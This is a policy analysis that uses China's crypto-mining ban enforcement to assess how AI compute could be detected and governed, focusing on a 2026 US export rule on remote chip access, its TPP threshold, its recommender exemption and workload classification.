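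Since the ban, some local governments have made data-centre operators responsible for mining by their customers. In June 2022 Shanghai told operators to check their own sites and their customers for mining and to sign a pledge within about two weeks. Those who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record, under 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022). Gansu province banned mining in the server rooms of a national data-centre programme, according to Forkast's *Gansu Province warns no crypto mining within national data centers*.

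### How much mining stopped

Anyone can calculate the hash rate of the whole Bitcoin network from its public ledger. The network sets a difficulty, which determines how many attempts a block takes on average, and changes it about every two weeks to keep blocks roughly ten minutes apart:

Hash rate = difficulty × 2^32 ÷ average number of seconds between blocks

For example, a difficulty of 140 trillion and a block every 600 seconds give about 1,000 EH/s.

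Because the ledger does not record where the machines are, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated their locations from data reported by four large pools. The pools used their customers' internet addresses to determine how much of their hash rate came from each country. The table uses the Centre's figures up to January 2022 and, after that, figures from Hashrate Index, a service of the mining company Luxor.

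| Period | China's reported share | Reported hash rate (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | |
| April 2021 | 46% | |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | About 40 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | 145 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 12.0% | 120 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 |

A November 2025 Reuters report, carried by LexisNexis, also put China's share of mining at 14%, the third-largest of any country. China was still third in the third quarter of 2026, behind the United States and Russia, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

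The fall to zero was almost certainly false. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) says miners could hardly have found or built secret sites for 30 EH/s in a month. It considers it more likely that many never stopped, but hid their location behind foreign proxy services, then switched to faster proxies inside China as they grew more confident. Speed matters because a miner with a slow connection sometimes finds a block too late to be paid for it. The same pool data gave Germany 3% of world mining and Ireland 2%, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

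The network's hash rate dropped 38% in June 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Proxies cannot hide a fall in the worldwide total, so the closures were real. If China still had its April share of 46% when the closures began, and all the lost hash rate was Chinese, its share would have fallen to about 13% (46 − 38 = 8, out of the remaining 62). Its true share in the summer of 2021 was therefore probably between zero and 13%, and it may have risen later as miners restarted.

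Another measure that did not depend on internet addresses came from April 2021, when a coal mine flood caused a blackout in Xinjiang and about a third of the world's Bitcoin hash rate stopped, according to Tully (2021), in *How much Bitcoin comes from dirty coal?*. Machine sales are a check on the later figures. Canaan, a large Chinese maker, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. The rise suggests that mining in China was still recovering well after its initial return in 2021, though some buyers may have sent their machines abroad.

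Lists of addresses seem to miss much of the mining. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 counted an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021. At Jiangsu's average of 2.4 kilowatts per address, these would have drawn about 260 megawatts. But the 30 EH/s that Cambridge attributed to China that September would have needed about 1,500 megawatts, assuming 50 joules per trillion hashes. Larger mines may account for the difference, because thousands of machines can share one address.

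The public hash rate also did not show how much mining the authorities stopped in Xinjiang in December 2025. An employee of the Chinese chip company Nano Labs wrote that computing power had fallen by 100 EH/s in a day, about 8%, and that at least 400,000 machines had shut down. An estimate based on one day's blocks is unreliable because miners find only about 144 a day, and chance alone typically changes that number by 12, which is also about 8%.

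TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) examined pools' own reports, which are more precise. It found that Foundry USA and Luxor, two pools that mainly serve North America, accounted for about 200 EH/s of the drop, and put the effect of the Chinese crackdown at only about 20 EH/s. TheEnergyMag could not confirm rumours that police had seized hundreds of thousands of machines in earlier raids in Xinjiang.

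China now has more hash rate than before the ban. It had 115 EH/s in late 2026, compared with about 90 EH/s in spring 2021, when it held 46% of a network that peaked at roughly 200 EH/s. But modern machines use much less electricity per hash. If typical machines used 50 joules per trillion hashes in 2021 and 20 in 2026, the power draw fell from about 4.5 gigawatts to 2.3. The ban has therefore roughly half achieved the government's goal of saving energy.

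### Results in other countries

Kazakhstan took in many of the miners who left China and had 18.1% of the world's hash rate in August 2021. Power cuts followed. The government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners, and by January 2022 the country's share had fallen to 13.2%. But its hash rate had fallen only 9%, from a peak of 27.3 EH/s to 24.8 EH/s. Most of the fall in its share came from growth elsewhere, so a country's share can be a misleading measure of enforcement.

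Iran licensed mining in 2019, then suspended even licensed mining during power shortages, from May to September 2021 and again the following winter. Pools still reported 3.75 EH/s from Iran in August 2021, during the first suspension. President Rouhani had said that about 85% of the country's mining was unlicensed, and the suspension evidently did not stop it. By January 2022 the reported figure had fallen to 0.23 EH/s. Iranian miners may have switched off their machines, or they may have started hiding their location, which US sanctions gave them another reason to do.

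The result in Kuwait is clearer because officials measured electricity use instead of internet addresses. In spring 2025 the energy ministry targeted about 100 homes in the Al-Wafrah area, some of which used up to 20 times the normal amount of power. Reuters reported that the area's electricity use fell by 55% within a week. Homes normally use similar amounts of power, so a house full of mining machines was easy to pick out.

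In Malaysia, mining is legal, but many miners steal their electricity. The energy ministry said in November 2025 that the national power company had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) since 2020 to illegal miners at 13,827 premises. Police have searched for these sites with heat-sensing drones and handheld power sensors. A power company can also find theft by comparing the electricity it sends to a neighbourhood with the total on customers' bills. These methods found thousands of sites, but people kept opening more.

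### What carries over to AI hardware

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so an outside observer can use a building's power supply or cooling equipment to estimate how much computing it could be doing, but not what the chips are computing. A mine and an AI data centre that draw the same power give off the same amount of heat. The buildings usually look different, but an AI site can look much like an ordinary cloud data centre.

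Changes in power draw over time give a weak hint about whether a site is training AI or mining. Thousands of chips in a training run often compute and wait in step, so their total power draw swings. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training its Llama 3 models. A mine usually draws steady power. But grid operators dislike large swings, so AI companies have started to smooth them out with batteries or by giving idle chips dummy work, which removes the clue.

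Power draw can show inspectors where to look, and the largest AI sites are easier to find this way because they draw hundreds of megawatts or more, many times as much as the average mine that Inner Mongolia closed. There are also fewer places to search. Jiangsu had 4,502 mining addresses in 2021 but only 284 operating data centres at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Inspectors could visit all 284 in a few months. China's industry ministry also began automated monitoring of computing power in January 2026, according to the *Financial Policy Information Weekly* (2026).

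Smaller training runs are harder to find this way. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in just under four months and would draw about 14 megawatts, including servers and cooling. That is slightly less than the average mine in Inner Mongolia. Newer chips would need less. A power company could see the site's demand, but many factories use as much power. If the site had its own gas turbines, the power company might not see it at all, as with the mines that bought directly from hydropower stations in Yunnan.

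Gaming cards in homes would be nearly impossible to find from their power use. An RTX 5090 draws at most 575 watts, less than an electric kettle. The raids in Kuwait succeeded because each house held many machines.

Every Bitcoin miner in a pool must keep contacting a service outside the building, and investigators can list those services. AI training has no equivalent. In ordinary training, the heavy traffic stays between chips on the same site. If a developer spreads a run over several sites, the data passes between the developer's own addresses, can be encrypted and may look like a backup. When a company runs a finished model for customers, its traffic looks like that of any other online service. The kind of network monitoring that found miners in Jiangsu and Zhejiang would therefore probably find very little AI work.

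AI also has no public total like Bitcoin's hash rate. In June 2021 anyone could see from the hash rate that 38% of the network had disappeared, whatever miners or officials said. A government that closed secret AI sites would not know what share of them it had found without an independent count of chips, compiled from sales records and inspections, and that count would contain errors. Even with Bitcoin's public hash rate, estimates of the December 2025 mining closures in Xinjiang differed by a factor of five.

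Electricity surcharges would hardly affect AI companies, because they earn much more from each kilowatt-hour than miners do. If an H100 rents for an assumed $2 an hour and uses 1.4 kilowatts with cooling, Hainan's surcharge of about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour costs 16 cents an hour, or 8% of the revenue. For an S19 miner in 2026, the same surcharge is more than twice the machine's revenue.

Regulators can control the supply of AI accelerators more easily than that of mining machines. China spent years trying to stop mining while Canaan openly sold mining machines there, so a miner who lost equipment in a raid could buy more. Only a few companies make AI accelerators, and a government that licenses their sale can make replacements scarce and expensive. A mine is also easier to move than an AI data centre, because its machines can be trucked to any shed with enough power, while racks of the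 latest accelerators take months to install.

The Fuzhou case shows the risk of a treaty that relies on governments to inspect their own territory. The city's most powerful official protected the mine, and inspectors from outside saw a staged performance. A government that secretly broke an AI agreement could protect a site in the same way, and it would also control the power and telecoms records. Foreign inspectors would therefore have less information than Chinese officials had about mining, and they would face a more capable opponent. Surprise visits and access to the machines could reduce this disadvantage. Zhejiang's inspectors used both to distinguish deliberate miners from victims of malware.

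How much undetected activity matters depends on the purpose of the rule. China's ban can still save electricity while 115 EH/s of Bitcoin mining goes undetected, but a treaty against dangerous training runs has much less room for error. If such a run needed only 14 megawatts, it would use about 0.6% of the power that hidden Bitcoin mines probably still draw in China.

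## Counting computing power and judging its use in data centres

An inspector outside a data centre can estimate its computing power from its electricity supply but can't tell what the chips are computing. The operator knows more because it assigns chips to customers, bills them by the hour and can read the chips' performance counters. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has depended on operators to apply a rule based on how much computing power a customer gets and, in one case, what the customer does with it.

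### From selling chips to renting them out

For years a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS repeated the opinion in 2014. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that some Chinese companies rented chips abroad to train AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot get the chips.

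In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The November rule takes a different legal route by controlling the chips instead of the rental service. A seller needs a licence to export a chip, or transfer it within a foreign country, if it knows the chip is going to a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to companies with their headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case.

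The rule also covers changes of use. If an operator in Singapore buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese company, it may then need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who had no part in the original export. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of US content does not apply.

The rule does not seem to cover data centres inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes it as a restriction on overseas data centres, and a sale between two companies in the same country is not an export. The House bill deals with access to computers in the United States, so the two measures would complement each other.

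Operators already supplying this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals can be contested. Operators may find it difficult to get an authoritative reading of the rule, because the agency they must ask did not draft it. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

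On the day the rule took effect, Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies, said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad, according to Chan.

### What 12,000,000 TPP means in chips

The rule sets the limit at an "aggregate TPP" (the sum of the chips' TPP) of more than 12,000,000. The table converts this into numbers of chips, using the TPP figures from earlier sections.

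| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass the limit | Does the rule count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | About 2,400 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,830 | About 760 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | About 575 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | About 335 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | About 215 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | About 2,270 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | About 1,790 | Yes |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | About 2,550 | No |
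| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | About 5,070 | No |

Five racks of 72 Blackwell chips each exceed the limit. They draw about 650 kilowatts, compared with 17 megawatts for the average cryptocurrency mine that Inner Mongolia closed in 2021, so an inspector could hardly find such a site from its power use. Enforcing the rule therefore depends on the operator's records.

The limit is low compared with leading training runs. At the H100's 16-bit speed, 12,000,000 TPP amounts to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations would take more than four years. But a smaller run can produce a useful model. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Those chips had a total TPP of about 32 million, so renting them abroad would now require a licence. A company could rent 750 of them, just under the limit, and do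 the same training in about five months without a licence.

The example shows a weakness of TPP, which measures speed but not how long a customer keeps the chips. A company exceeds the limit if it rents 800 H100s for a weekend but not if it rents 700 for a year, which would give it more than twice the chip-hours that DeepSeek used to train V3.

It is also unclear whether an operator must add up the computing power it supplies to different customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to supplying "companies" in one passage and "an entity" in another. An operator with 20 unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 100 H100s, supplies about 32 million TPP in total but only 1.6 million to each. Adding them up would be safer for the operator, but it would require licences for chips that no single customer could use for a large training run.

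The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centres". According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites connected so that they work as one, for example by sharing tasks and keeping copies of the same data. So a cloud company cannot avoid the limit by putting 400 H100s in each of two linked buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the computing power they supply to these customers from the rest.

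A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of two unrelated companies. The sites would share nothing until the customer connected them, perhaps with a training method such as DiLoCo that needs little communication. Each operator would see only its own half. An operator could ask customers to declare what they rent elsewhere, but could not easily check the answers.

### Why a hall of gaming cards may not count

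The rule applies only to listed items. According to Morrison Foerster, these are the chips in 3A090 (except HBM sold separately), the computers in 4A090, and some related products. The RTX 4090 and 5090 are therefore listed, but the 4090D is not, even in a data centre.

A hall with 10,000 RTX 4090Ds would have a total TPP of about 47 million, nearly four times the limit and equal to about 3,000 H100s, but the rule would count none of it. An operator could also rent out any number of H20s, which are also unlisted.

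BIS did not have to limit the rule in this way. Its 2022 restriction on supercomputers covers ordinary parts, even a standard laptop, if the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer. A similar clause here would require a licence for unlisted chips used in a hall above 12,000,000 TPP. Sellers of gaming cards would have to ask large buyers what they planned to build, but would not need to ask the great majority of their customers.

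### Knowing the customer

An operator has to work out where its customer's ultimate parent is based. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership and control. In practice the operator has at least three questions to answer:

1. Where are the customer's headquarters, and where are those of the company that ultimately owns it?
2. Does the customer use the chips itself or resell access to them?
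3. If it resells, who are its own customers, and how much do they rent?

The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so it can apply to an operator whose French reseller has Chinese customers. An operator that rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand to a Chinese cloud company is also supplying a company based in China, even if the final users are Thai banks.

Customers who pay for answers from a model are harder to classify. A company in Shanghai that sends millions of questions a day to a chatbot in Ireland never rents a chip, but it uses computing power indirectly, and an operator could estimate how many chips the answers take. It is not clear from the phrase whether the drafters meant to include such customers.

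BIS had already asked about remote users in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China. Under BIS's conditions, a buyer of H200s must screen its own cloud customers. The applicant must list remote users who are in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent company is in one of them. The November rule covers all arms-embargoed countries, so an operator can't simply reuse the shorter January list. There were 22 such countries in January 2025, including Cambodia, Lebanon and Zimbabwe, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

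Company records can mislead. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Its registration in Singapore shows little about who funds it or uses its machines. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, says cloud companies should expect to verify customers and document individual transactions.

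The quantity limit makes these checks practical. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per GPU, renting 760 H100s costs about $13 million a year. A customer that size normally signs a contract and deals with a salesperson, so the operator can ask for ownership documents and turn the customer away if it doesn't provide them. Investigating everyone who rents one GPU for an afternoon would be much harder.

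A customer could split its order among 76 accounts of ten chips each, and an operator that checked each account separately would miss this. But the accounts would be of little use for one large model unless they exchanged data, so heavy traffic between supposedly unrelated accounts is a good reason to examine them together. A shared payment method is another good reason.

### The exemption for recommender systems

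The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives online shops and social media companies as examples. It exempts these systems because it says they "do not pose the same national security threat" as the advanced models the rule is aimed at, which could help with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.

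Without the exemption, the rule would probably apply to many businesses that have little to do with advanced AI models. Large shopping and video services run recommendation systems on thousands of GPUs, and a Chinese shopping company with European customers has a good reason to run its system in Europe.

The reason is open to objection. BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the threats it wants to prevent, and a social media recommender decides which posts people see. Congress was worried enough about this to pass a law in 2024 requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. BIS could reply that withholding chips in Malaysia would not stop a Chinese company from running a recommender on hardware elsewhere, but the same could be said of language models.

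The larger difficulty is that the exemption depends on what the customer does after the contract begins. Suppose a Chinese shopping company rents 2,000 H100s for recommendations but uses them to train language models for eight hours each night, when it has fewer shoppers. In about six months, it would use 2.8 million chip-hours, as many as it took to train DeepSeek V3. The operator would still have a truthful contract for a legitimate daytime business.

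BIS's explanation puts the exemption straight after the 90-day deadline, which suggests that operators already supplying recommenders can continue without a licence. However, Morrison Foerster treats the relationship between the two provisions as an issue for operators to consider. An operator relying on the exemption would want evidence of its customers' use from before and after November.

### What an operator's records show

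Nvidia's monitoring software reports how much of the time a chip's matrix units, 64-bit units and memory are busy, how much memory is in use, how much power the chip draws and how much data crosses its links. It does this without reading the customer's data. The table shows the expected pattern for each kind of work.

| Work | Matrix units | 64-bit units | Memory in use | Links between chips | Traffic with the outside |
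|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a language model | Busy almost all the time | Idle | Nearly full | Heavy, at regular intervals | Little, apart from loading data |
| Running a chatbot | Busy in bursts | Idle | Nearly full | Moderate | Many long replies sent in small pieces |
| Older recommenders | Partly busy | Idle | Full of large lookup tables | Heavy and irregular | Many short requests, or a stream of records of clicks |
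| Physics simulation | Mostly idle | Busy | Varies | Regular, mainly between neighbours | Little |
| Pearl mining | Busy all the time | Idle | About 3 GB | None | Tiny, regular messages to a pool |

Simulations that use 64-bit numbers and Pearl mining should be easy to recognise. Researchers have tested some of the other distinctions.

In 2022 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge, which asks contestants to identify the neural network design used in a training job from one minute of GPU measurements. The dataset contains more than 3,000 jobs from the university's computing cluster, each labelled with one of 26 designs. Contestants get seven measurements (two kinds of utilisation, free and used memory, two temperatures and power draw). The organisers' simple methods got roughly nine in ten right for a minute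 from the middle of a job, but did worse with the first minute, when most programs are loading data and look alike.

That is a good result given so little information. But every job in the challenge trained a neural network, so the challenge doesn't test whether a classifier can separate AI from other work. The researchers also knew all 26 designs in advance, and no user was trying to hide anything.

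Taxonomist, an earlier system that researchers at Boston University and Sandia National Laboratories developed in 2018, learned the resource use of known supercomputer applications and labelled a job "unknown" if it did not resemble any of them closely enough. Its results were nearly perfect in tests that included cryptocurrency miners and six months of jobs from a working supercomputer. An "unknown" label is more useful than a forced guess to an operator checking the recommender exemption, because the operator can then ask the customer what the job is.

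Researchers have studied mining more than any other kind of hidden work. Russo, Šrndić and Laskov (2021) built a detector that needs only summaries of network connections, not their contents. It looks at the timing of messages between a miner and its pool, and caught 98.9% of mining traffic with false alarms in 0.05% of cases. It also recognised pools it had never seen and still worked when miners used encryption or proxies, both of which defeat a blacklist of addresses. The miner can't easily change this timing because the pool determines it, whereas a company training its own model can arrange its traffic as it likes.

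In November 2025 Microsoft researchers published Whisper Leak, a method of guessing the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data packets. For many of the 28 models they tested, it identified conversations about a chosen topic with very few errors. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral then added random padding to their replies, which made the method much less effective, but the researchers found that no single countermeasure removed the signal completely. Packet size and timing could also help an operator distinguish a chatbot from a recommender, which sends a short list instead of a long reply. However, records that reveal the type of work may also reveal private information, such as the topics of conversations.

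Recommenders are becoming harder to separate from language models on any of these measurements. In 2025 Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, described OneRec, a system that produces recommendations as a series of tokens, much as a chatbot produces words. Training such a recommender uses the same matrix units as training a language model and exchanges data between chips in much the same way. The operator would probably need to see the training data or the program to tell them apart.

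Disguising a job also makes it less efficient. A customer could add pointless calculations to make training look like something else, but if these took a fifth of the chips' time, the job would need 25% more chip-hours. The customer could also reduce traffic between chips with a method like DiLoCo, at some loss of efficiency. The added expense may deter a company that rents chips at market prices, but probably not one backed by a government.

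A classifier works much better when the operator first narrows down which jobs to check. Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 GPU jobs a month, 50 of which are hidden language-model training, and its classifier is wrong about 5% of the time. The classifier would flag about 5,000 harmless jobs along with 47 or 48 of the hidden ones. If the company ran it only on 200 jobs by large customers claiming the recommender exemption, it would flag about ten harmless ones, few enough for an engineer to call each customer.

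An operator can also avoid much of the guessing by running the recommender software itself, so that the customer supplies data but can't start other programs. The rule could make this a condition of the exemption for the largest customers, and require the others to keep a log of their jobs, with random checks. Large companies would object that outsiders might learn valuable secrets about how their recommenders work.

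### Counting in H100-equivalents

Rules based on quantity need a common unit, and policy writers often use the H100-equivalent. A simple way to calculate it is to divide a chip's TPP by the H100's. The unit is easier to picture than TPP, but it omits the same information.

| Chip | H100-equivalents by TPP | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
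| B300 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| RTX 4090D | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

Thresholds in earlier rules and proposals differ enormously when converted to H100s.

- President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, with all the machines in one data centre and fast links between them. This is about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits but only about 50,000 at 8 bits, because the order did not give a precision.
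- BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the January 2025 rule that the November rule repealed, set a quota of 790,000,000 TPP for each of a large group of countries. Perkins Coie puts this at roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. One of the rule's licence exceptions required exporters to notify BIS of any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, according to JD Supra, which is about 200 H100s.
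- The November 2026 rule sets its limit at about 760 H100s.

The lowest threshold comes from a proposed treaty. In November 2025 Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that would go unmonitored, would take two years at peak speed to perform 10^24 operations, so a cheater with one such cluster could not quickly exceed the training limit.

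Even a monitoring threshold as low as 16 H100s would miss some important clusters if it were set in TPP. A cluster of 100 H20s has a TPP of about 237,000, below the 253,000 of 16 H100s. But it has the memory bandwidth of 119 H100s, so it could run models for many users without being monitored.

The draft defines AI chips as those designed mainly for AI, adds that other hardware may count if people can effectively repurpose it, and leaves the precise definition to an annex. Gaming cards are the obvious candidates. At a TPP of about 3,600 each, 71 RTX 5080s reach 16 H100-equivalents, so a large internet café or a film studio could qualify as a monitored cluster. Inspectors would waste a lot of time on such places.

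Leaving gaming cards out creates the opposite problem. A thousand RTX 5080s running at peak speed could perform 10^24 operations in about 51 days. In practice, their slow links and small memory would make the work take several times longer, but their owner could still break the ban within a year.

One compromise would be to set a higher limit for gaming cards and count only those under one owner's control. If the limit were 1,000 cards with a TPP above 1,000, hardly any café or studio would reach it. An inspector could use purchase records to find a hall of that size, but not a network of volunteers who each own one card.

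### Effects on false alarms and misses

The table compares three rules in four cases where a Chinese organisation rents machines abroad. The first rule requires a licence for any amount of a listed chip, the second is BIS's rule, and the third requires monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents of any chip, including gaming cards.

| User | Any listed chip | More than 12,000,000 TPP of listed chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents of any chip |
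|---|---|---|---|
| University with 100 H100s for chemistry | Caught | Not caught | Caught |
| Start-up training a language model on 700 H100s for a year | Caught | Not caught | Caught |
| AI company with 5,000 RTX 4090Ds | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |
| Online shop with 2,000 H100s for recommendations | Caught | Exempt | Caught |

BIS's rule avoids false alarms about the university and the shop, but it misses the start-up and the AI company. The third rule flags everyone, including the two users that pose little danger, so inspectors would have to separate those two from the rest afterwards.

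A lower limit also makes it harder to split up an order. A company needs about 320 H100s to match the chip-hours of DeepSeek V3's training within a year. It could rent them all from one operator under BIS's rule, but under the third rule it would need 20 separate clusters, each too small to trigger monitoring. It could set up 20 companies to rent them, but each additional company would make it more likely that somebody notices.

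BIS could catch the start-up without lowering its limit by also counting chip-hours. If a licence were required for more than 12,000,000 TPP at any time or for the equivalent of two million H100-hours in a year, the start-up's 700 H100s would pass the second limit in about four months. The university's 100 chips would use only 876,000 hours in a year. Operators already have chip-hour figures because they bill by the hour.
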